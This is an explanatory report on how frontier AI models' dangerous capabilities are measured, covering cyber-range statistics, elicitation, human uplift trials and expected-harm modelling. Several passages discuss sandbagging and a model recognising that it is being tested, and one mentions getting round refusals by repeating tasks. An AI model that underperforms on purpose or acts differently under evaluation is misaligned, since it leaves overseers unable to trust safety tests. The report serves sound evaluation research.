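A model's true success rate is the proportion of runs it would complete if the assessor repeated the test forever. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a result as high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time.

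For zero successes, the upper limit is easy to work out. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, so

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

A model that fails all ten runs could therefore still have a true success rate of about 31%. The other limits need a computer, but the principle is the same:

| Full attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
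| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for GPT-5.5's three counts overlap almost completely, so its true rate may not have changed. If that rate were 20% throughout, about 77% of batches of ten runs would produce one, two or three full attacks.

Even the doubling from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The improvement is probably real, though, because the newer checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed that range, an attack on an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower".

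More runs would help. An assessor would need 72 runs without a success to bring the upper limit below 5%. The UK institute put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so 72 runs would cost roughly $6,100, which seems affordable for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the model and test stay the same.

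An attacker may also get more than one attempt. With a true success rate of 20%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts.

Allowing repeated attempts also raises the scores companies report. OpenAI counts a scenario in its own cyber range as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. By that measure, GPT-5.5 passed 14 out of 15 scenarios, or 93%. But a model that succeeds in only 10% of trials would have about an 81% chance of passing a scenario. Reading the 93% as a per-trial success rate could therefore greatly overstate the model's reliability.

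### How a score can mislead

Elicitation means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. If they do this badly, the model will look safer than it is. AI 800-1 therefore asks developers to maximise performance and to allow for any gap between their effort and an attacker's. Refusals are one sign of weak elicitation. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some single tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute got answers just by repeating them a few times. The institute did not try to tune its setup for the open models and said that this probably understated their abilities slightly.

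The token budget can change a result even when the testers do everything else well. For one comparison of models over time, the UK institute limited each task to 2.5 million tokens. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 scored below 100% on one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt once the institute removed the limit. On the 32-step range, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A score is therefore very hard to interpret without a stated budget, and if performance is still rising at the limit, the test has probably not found the model's best performance.

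Runs with equal token budgets can also differ in cost. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 71 of these runs could be bought for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs might not help an attacker if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but an assessor should consider the price difference when the threat profile describes someone with little money.

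Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. If test questions or their answers were in the training data, the model may be remembering a solution instead of working one out. This is a particular concern for OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises because they are publicly available. The institute asks developers to avoid such overlap and measure how much remains. A model that does well on published problems and much worse on new ones that seem similarly difficult may be contaminated, but the new problems may also be harder than they seem.

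Saturation is easier to spot. Since at least February 2026, every leading model has solved all the UK institute's basic cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on single tasks in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular had earlier scored GPT-5.5 at 92% on vulnerability research, higher than the 85% it later gave the newer Sol. Either a difference of several points means little, or Irregular had changed the tasks, in which case the three models cannot safely be compared.

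A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. One worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, for example because a high score would lead to restrictions. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, searched the text GPT-5.5 produced during safety tests for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. It found moderate or stronger signs in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

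Apollo tested for sandbagging by giving GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions. The model scored 99.6%, so it did not appear to sandbag. However, 52% of the samples in that condition showed signs that the model had recognised the test, and in some the model explicitly called it a sandbagging evaluation. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it recognised what Apollo was testing. Such recognition would be harder to detect if the model wrote nothing about it.

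### Ruling a danger out

Despite these problems, a low score can be strong evidence when the test covers a step that the attacker can't avoid. If a person and a model together succeed at that step only 5% of the time, the whole attack can't succeed more than 5% of the time, however easy the other steps are. High scores on some steps don't guarantee a high overall rate. If an attack has four steps and the assessor finds a 90% success rate at each of three, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9³, or about 73%, or close to zero if the fourth step is very hard.

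Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that an impressive answer from a model did not necessarily help people more than a search engine would. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted weapons plans as equal to an expert's. But when the researchers compared people with and without the model, they confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

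A model's failure on a test can rule out a risk only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would, with a similar budget and enough runs, and the attacker has no way around the failed step, such as hiring an expert or using another model. OpenAI's test of vulnerability research comes closer to meeting these conditions than most. It used real, widely deployed software and let GPT-5.5 work for days with a large computing budget. The model found credible leads but did not independently produce a complete working exploit, and OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model had not reached its Critical threshold. A state with more money and skilled staff might still have got further.

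The UK institute was more cautious when the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed the industrial-control range. It did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint's three successes justified this caution, since anyone who had ruled out the whole attack after the earlier failure would have had to revise that judgement for the newer version.

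## Measuring uplift with human participants

A model may answer virology questions better than an expert and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong. An uplift trial tests whether a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. These trials are slow and expensive, and most of the published ones had too few participants to support firm conclusions.

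### How to run an uplift trial

The basic design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat profile and randomly assign them to use either the model or the baseline tools. Everyone attempts the same proxy task. The researchers decide in advance what counts as success, and graders who don't know who had the model score the results. The researchers then report the difference between the two groups, with an interval showing its uncertainty.

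A participant needs some education, but not too much, to resemble a novice attacker. In a trial at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of education for most kinds of weapon. For the biological part, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have finished a biology degree. The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527. Determination is much harder to match than education, because a study volunteer is unlikely to be as persistent as someone who wants to kill people.

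Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might pick the model, and the results of their effort would look like uplift from the model.

Comparing a group that uses the model with one that doesn't is enough to measure uplift, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the model alone. If the model does as well as the people using it, they may just be passing on its answers. If it does better than they do, they are not using its full capability.

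Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to check that results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks, but they give two different standards. In the main text, they suggest that the proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in the other tasks. In the appendix, they ask only for a correlation of 0.25, which means explaining about 6% of the variation (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Researchers can't ethically test whether proxy results predict results with a real weapon, so that step still depends on judgement.

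*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a task that few people can finish without the model. It also recommends dividing the task into parts that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier part, so that one early mistake doesn't hide what they could have done later.

Researchers usually fix a trial's outcome measure in advance by preregistering the trial, which means filing the plan with a registry before collecting data. This stops them from searching through many measures for one that gives the answer they want. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure registry for trials with sensitive methods. The plan should also state how large an effect would matter. Gupta and colleagues required an improvement to be statistically significant and at least 10%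 of the scale, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Graders can work without knowing which participants had a chatbot, but the participants themselves know, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Gupta and colleagues report that a 2025 working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, identified recruitment, realism and statistical power as key difficulties in trials of people working with AI. Low statistical power, which means a trial has little chance of detecting an effect that exists, has probably been the most damaging so far.

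### Early trials and company trials

RAND's red-team study, published in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 teams plan a biological attack, each randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The plans made with a model scored slightly lower for viability. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time. With only four to six teams in each condition, the study could have missed a substantial effect.

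OpenAI's 2024 study divided 100 participants into groups of 25 and also found no significant improvement. Gupta and colleagues say OpenAI's evaluations lacked control groups, but Vaccaro and colleagues list the 2024 study as a comparison between groups and give the group sizes. The second account is more specific and probably correct.

Vaccaro and colleagues also collected the uplift ratios in Anthropic's system cards. Each ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it.

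| Trial | Participants | Task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Research tasks related to biological threats | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Not given | Plan the acquisition of a biological weapon | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 card | Not given | Plan the acquisition of a biological weapon | Opus 4: 2.5, significant; Sonnet 4: 1.7 and Sonnet 3.7: 1.5, not significant |
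| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 card | Not given | Reconstruct a virus | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |

Sonnet 3.7 apparently scored 2.1 on the acquisition task in one trial and 1.5 in the next. The participants, the scoring or the control group's performance may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance. The same explanations could account for the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

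Suppose a company treats a doubling as its warning signal. A ratio of 1.97 falls just short, but an interval from 1.9 to 2.0 would suggest that the true ratio is close to the threshold, while an interval from 1.2 to 3.2 would leave open whether it is well below or well above. Outsiders can't estimate the interval without the number of participants and the spread of their scores.

Gupta and colleagues published much more about their trial, which used an unnamed pre-release model. For each of four kinds of weapon, one group wrote a plan with the model and another wrote one without it. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Each group had 35 to 49 people. This design measures the model's effect on writing a plan separately from its effect on improving one, and for at least one kind of weapon the two effects were significant in opposite directions.

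The researchers counted uplift as confirmed only if an improvement appeared in both comparisons and survived a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each measure as the number of measures grows. Only the radiological plans met this rule. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the correction can hide real risks, and they recommend reporting the uncorrected results too. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. On that view, the strict rule makes the radiological result more convincing and the null result for biology less so.

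### Trials in a real laboratory

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested practical skill with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Each participant had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with harmless materials.

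Four of the five people with o1 finished within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. Three people with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt. The researchers had also planned to confirm success with a chemical test for the intended product. By that measure, their results include three successes with o1 and two without.

The groups were far too small to measure uplift. One extra success moves a group's rate by 20 percentage points, and even five successes against two would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have raised the success rate in both groups.

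Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people and tasks vary so much. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Close observation like this can explain why a model helps or fails, but assessors estimating risk also need to know how often it helps.

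One suggested rule of thumb for sample size is at least 100 people with the model if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. The aim is to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers switched off, and the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI search summaries, for the control group.

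Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic substitutes. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that assessors could not tell which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
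|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, participants who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Participants with access to the models succeeded on the main outcome 0.79 times as often as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, the advantage of the group with the models narrowly missed significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who met the attendance rule (p = 0.025). An assessor should normally prefer the result for all participants, because access to a model might affect who drops out. In this study, similar numbers left each group, so this may not have mattered much. A bigger concern is that the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons,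 which makes it more likely that one result would be significant by chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that interval. The upper limit is the same as the one for the main outcome by coincidence. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned.

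### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and that a new model doubles this to 13.2%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

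n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 317

The trial would therefore need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total, but 153 took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. This would lower the requirement to about 250 per group, still more than three times the number they had.

Simulations based on pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. Detecting a gap that large with 90% power takes about 75 people per group. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them. Both forecasts put the success rates too high and implied that the models would have a large effect.

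The required number depends heavily on the starting rate and on the size of effect that matters:

| Success rate without and with the model | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% and 13.2% (doubling) | 80% | About 320 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% (doubling) | 95% | About 530 |
| 6.6% and 33% (fivefold) | 95% | About 53 |
| 30% and 60% (doubling) | 80% | About 40 |

These are two-sided approximations, and they are rougher when very few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, giving a fivefold increase as an example. The trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough to meet that standard for a fivefold increase. But that threshold seems much too high, because a trial designed around it could easily fail to detect a tripling of the success rate.

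Running 39 four-hour sessions for 640 people would take about 100,000 hours of laboratory time. A study can use fewer people if it measures an outcome that more of them reach. If 30% succeed without the model, 40 people per group are enough to detect a doubling. But an easier outcome, such as finishing one early step, is further from the harm in the threat profile.

### Two readings of a null result

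The 5.2% and 6.6% in the trial by Hong and colleagues could mean that mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help. Other findings from the trial give this some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and participants who had access to them came to see them as less useful over the weeks.

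The trial may instead have been too small to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. People with models had higher success rates than those without in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step. A modest benefit would produce this pattern in a trial where hardly anyone finished.

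The intervals make a fivefold increase very unlikely for these participants and models, but they easily include a doubling. It is therefore fair to describe the main result as "no significant difference", but this does not show that there was no uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to support the stronger claim. Researchers decide in advance the largest uplift they would consider too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The same data from Hong and colleagues would have passed this test with a limit of five times but failed it with a limit of two times.

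The RAND study is even weaker evidence that language models don't help. It had 15 teams, with a handful in each condition, and it tested models from 2023.

### Ratios, percentage points and floor effects

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people do at a computer. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. It reports that novices with models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times more accurate than a control group with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

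That figure is an odds ratio, and odds compare successes with failures. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The gap between odds ratios and ratios of success rates widens as success becomes more common, so an assessor should check which one a report uses.

The choice between a ratio and a percentage-point difference matters even more. Here is the same result next to the one for cell culture:

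| | Without models | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 points |
| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |

Measured as a ratio, the effect is far larger on computer tasks than in cell culture, but the models added slightly more successes per hundred people in cell culture. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios because ratios can be compared across tasks scored on different scales. The number of extra successes is usually more useful for estimating harm.

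Ratios are also hard to interpret when the success rate without the model is high or zero. If 55.3% of people already succeed, no model can double the rate, because the highest possible ratio is about 1.8. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, which deserves the closest scrutiny, but it could also be due to luck. If one person in a trial succeeds by chance, there is about a 50% probability that they were in the group with the model. Publishing the two success rates avoids most of these problems.

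A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, with or without help. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody can finish unaided, so that successes with the model stand out. This works if the model makes a big difference, but if the difference is moderate, both groups' success rates stay close to zero and the trial shows very little. This is roughly what happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Recording partial progress helps, though participants who get further through a procedure and still fail have not produced anything.

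### Novices, experts and practice with models

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. The experts did not have models, so this comparison doesn't measure expert uplift. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The result shows that a novice with a model and ample time can match an expert who has neither, which is still worrying but less dramatic than it first sounds.

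The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with models 25%. Some of those novices would apparently have done better by copying the model's answer. A result for assisted novices is not an upper limit on what later users could achieve, because they may learn to rely on models more effectively.

Practice could matter in the laboratory too. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. An attacker might have used these tools every day for years. The trial also barred participants from studying outside the sessions, so its results probably understate what a determined person could do. But they probably also overstate it in another respect, because the trial supplied a working laboratory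 and materials that a real novice would have to obtain.

An attacker's motivation is hard to reproduce in a study. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, but nobody knows how well a bonus substitutes for resentment built up over years. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that payment can stand in for an attacker's motivation but may also attract people who approach the task differently.

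The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and says the amount of uplift may depend on what users already know. Experts may gain more than novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, or less because they could have done the work without a model. People trained in a neighbouring field could be the most important case, since a model might supply exactly the knowledge they lack.

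A trial with undergraduates therefore gives little evidence about the well-resourced teams described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. World-leading specialists are too rare to recruit 320 for each group, so assessors will have to rely on smaller studies and expert judgement.

### A trial of cyber uplift

There is at least one substantial controlled trial of cyber uplift. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it from RAND, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of several linked tasks. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. (An earlier study by Meta, with 62 of its own volunteers, also found no significant effect, according to Vaccaro and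 colleagues.)

Most differences in how often participants completed a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. That may mean AI helps less skilled people more, but the evidence is limited. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, which is another floor effect.

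Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both exclude participants who failed. If AI helped some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the figures would understate the time it saved.

Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues tested models with the classifiers off. Both measurements are useful, but a null result with safeguards on may not hold if attackers bypass them or use an open model without any. An assessor should state whether the participants' models had safeguards on.

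### When the models are out of date

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best evidence on practical biological uplift comes from systems that developers have since replaced several times.

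The cyber trial became outdated even faster. RAND published it in May 2026 and a retest less than a month later. In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running two of Anthropic's 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge, though a person had to step in when a process froze. Human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with the chatbots of August 2025.

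The retest had no new human participants, so it doesn't show how many novices would manage to install and direct the agent. But when a model can do the whole task alone, the user's skill matters much less, so a cheap test of the model can replace much of an expensive human trial. This works for cyberattacks because the whole task is done on computers. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, and testing the model alone cannot show whether a novice could do it.

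Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = b₁ × score on benchmark 1 + b₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights (b₁, b₂, etc.) from past trials and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. That would save a great deal of time, but there are too few comparable trials to estimate the weights reliably. Four of the nine entries in their own review have no uplift ratio, and the others used different tasks and scoring. A formula based on 2025 chatbots would probably also have missed the change Sperisen and colleagues found, because those chatbots advised a human attacker, while the newer models carried out the attack themselves.

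## Turning test results into expected harm

An uplift trial might show that a model triples criminals' success rate in attacks on companies. That could mean thousands of extra successful attacks a year or hardly any, depending on how many criminals try. A benchmark score is even less informative, because the test involves no criminals or victims. To turn either result into a risk estimate, an assessor also has to estimate how often people will attempt the attack and how much harm each successful attack will do.

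### The expected-harm formula

Expected harm is the average yearly harm an assessor predicts from one kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and the figure at the baseline.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $80 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 12%, an uplift ratio of 3, expected harm rises to $240 million, so the model adds $160 million. If easier attacks also attract more criminals and attempts rise to 1,500, it adds $280 million. For a rarer attack with 10 attempts a year, the uplift ratio is still 3, but the model adds just $1.6 million.

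Errors in the three estimates also multiply, so an assessor who makes each one twice as high as it should be will get a result eight times too high.

### The six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to fill in the formula. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI may attract new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. Their method has six steps:

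1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In their cyber example this gives 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are realistic and likely to show an effect from AI.
2. Break each scenario into a chain of steps and list the quantities to estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity for a world with little or no AI, using incident reports, historical rates and expert review.
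4. Choose "key risk indicators", such as benchmark scores, that may show how much a model could help with each step.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

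The fifth step links test results to harm, and it depends almost entirely on judgement. Experts look at a benchmark task and imagine a model that solves it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this model would complete one step of an attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value falls in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used the same approach on a smaller scale.

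The researchers use one of three rules to combine steps. If the attacker must complete every step, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance of success is one minus the chance that every method fails. If trying one method rules out the others, they treat the methods as a choice.

Multiplying averages can still underestimate harm when the quantities rise together. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. In one, AI barely helps, and attackers make 1,000 attempts with a 5% success rate. In the other, it helps a lot, and they make 3,000 attempts with a 15% success rate. The average number of successes is (50 + 450) ÷ 2 = 250, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 2,000 × 10% = 200. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link between success and the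 number of attackers. They also expect to underestimate total harm where rare, enormous losses account for much of it, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

### What the cyber experts estimated

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. (Anterola and colleagues cite this study as Barrett's.) Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because it alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on five simulated experts, created by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles.

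The simulated experts were a doubtful substitute for human experts. On the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

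In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 had increased expected harm. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce it. The researchers attribute these apparent reductions partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower than the baseline ranges and left out some of the high values. None of the four quantities (attackers, attempts, success and damage) was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, so a trial that measured only success would have missed much of the estimated effect.

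The benchmarks became outdated quickly. When the researchers ran their simulations, the best model they considered solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as saturated. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are more useful for finding where experts disagree, since two people can both call a risk "significant" without noticing that their estimates differ tenfold.

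### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use these uncertain estimates indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then uses a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within it. That capability becomes the threshold the company tests for.

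Other industries set limits on risk directly. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to use this way in release decisions. They want the estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not to be the only basis for them.

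They argue that a risk limit provides a reason for setting a capability threshold at a particular level and makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk once a model is finished. But they also point out that a company may be tempted to produce artificially low risk estimates, and that somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision.

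The compromise seems sensible because assessors can repeat a capability test, which they can't do with a year of real cybercrime. A company could still be tempted to use a risk model that underestimates harm when it sets the threshold, but it would have to do so before it knew the test results, and outsiders would have time to object.

### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues apply these ideas to a common minimum standard for AI companies. Their cyber calculation starts with an outside estimate, based on victim surveys and global spending on cyber defence, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). They treat this figure as the harm without AI, although it dates from early 2026 and so probably includes some AI-assisted crime.

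They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many extra attempts people would make if a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview were open to the public. For phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year, add 20%, assume that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, and put the loss at $10,000 each:

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of existing and extra attempts | Added harm |
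|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 20% | 10%, 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 10%, 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 17%, 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, small companies | $55 billion | 10% | 20%, 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover, large companies | $100 billion | 10% | 50%, 60% | $12 billion |
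| Data theft and extortion, large companies | $50 billion | 10% | 50%, 60% | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of advanced attack | $90 billion | 2–5% | 10–20%, 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows are common, mostly low-skill crime, and they account for $49.65 billion of the added harm, or 73%.

The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own guesses. Only the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate against large companies come from outside evidence. The researchers chose the attempts, success rates and losses in the ten baseline rows so that the rows would add up to $500 billion. Some of the results look odd. For example, the baseline includes six attacks a year on critical infrastructure that cost $3 billion each, but it would be hard to name six such attacks in any recent year.

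The 60% is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview fully completed the 32-step cyber range (six of ten), and it does not measure crime either. The range has no active defenders. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers multiply estimates for each phase of such an attack and get 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using 8.4% in the table would lower the total to about $52 billion.

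The table also counts only the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the model too, and their success rates in the first six rows rose to the same levels, the formula would give about $164 billion of added harm. The $67.9 billion figure is not an upper bound if existing attackers also improve, or if autonomous agents make far more attempts than people could. The researchers call it one because they set the benefits of defensive AI to zero.

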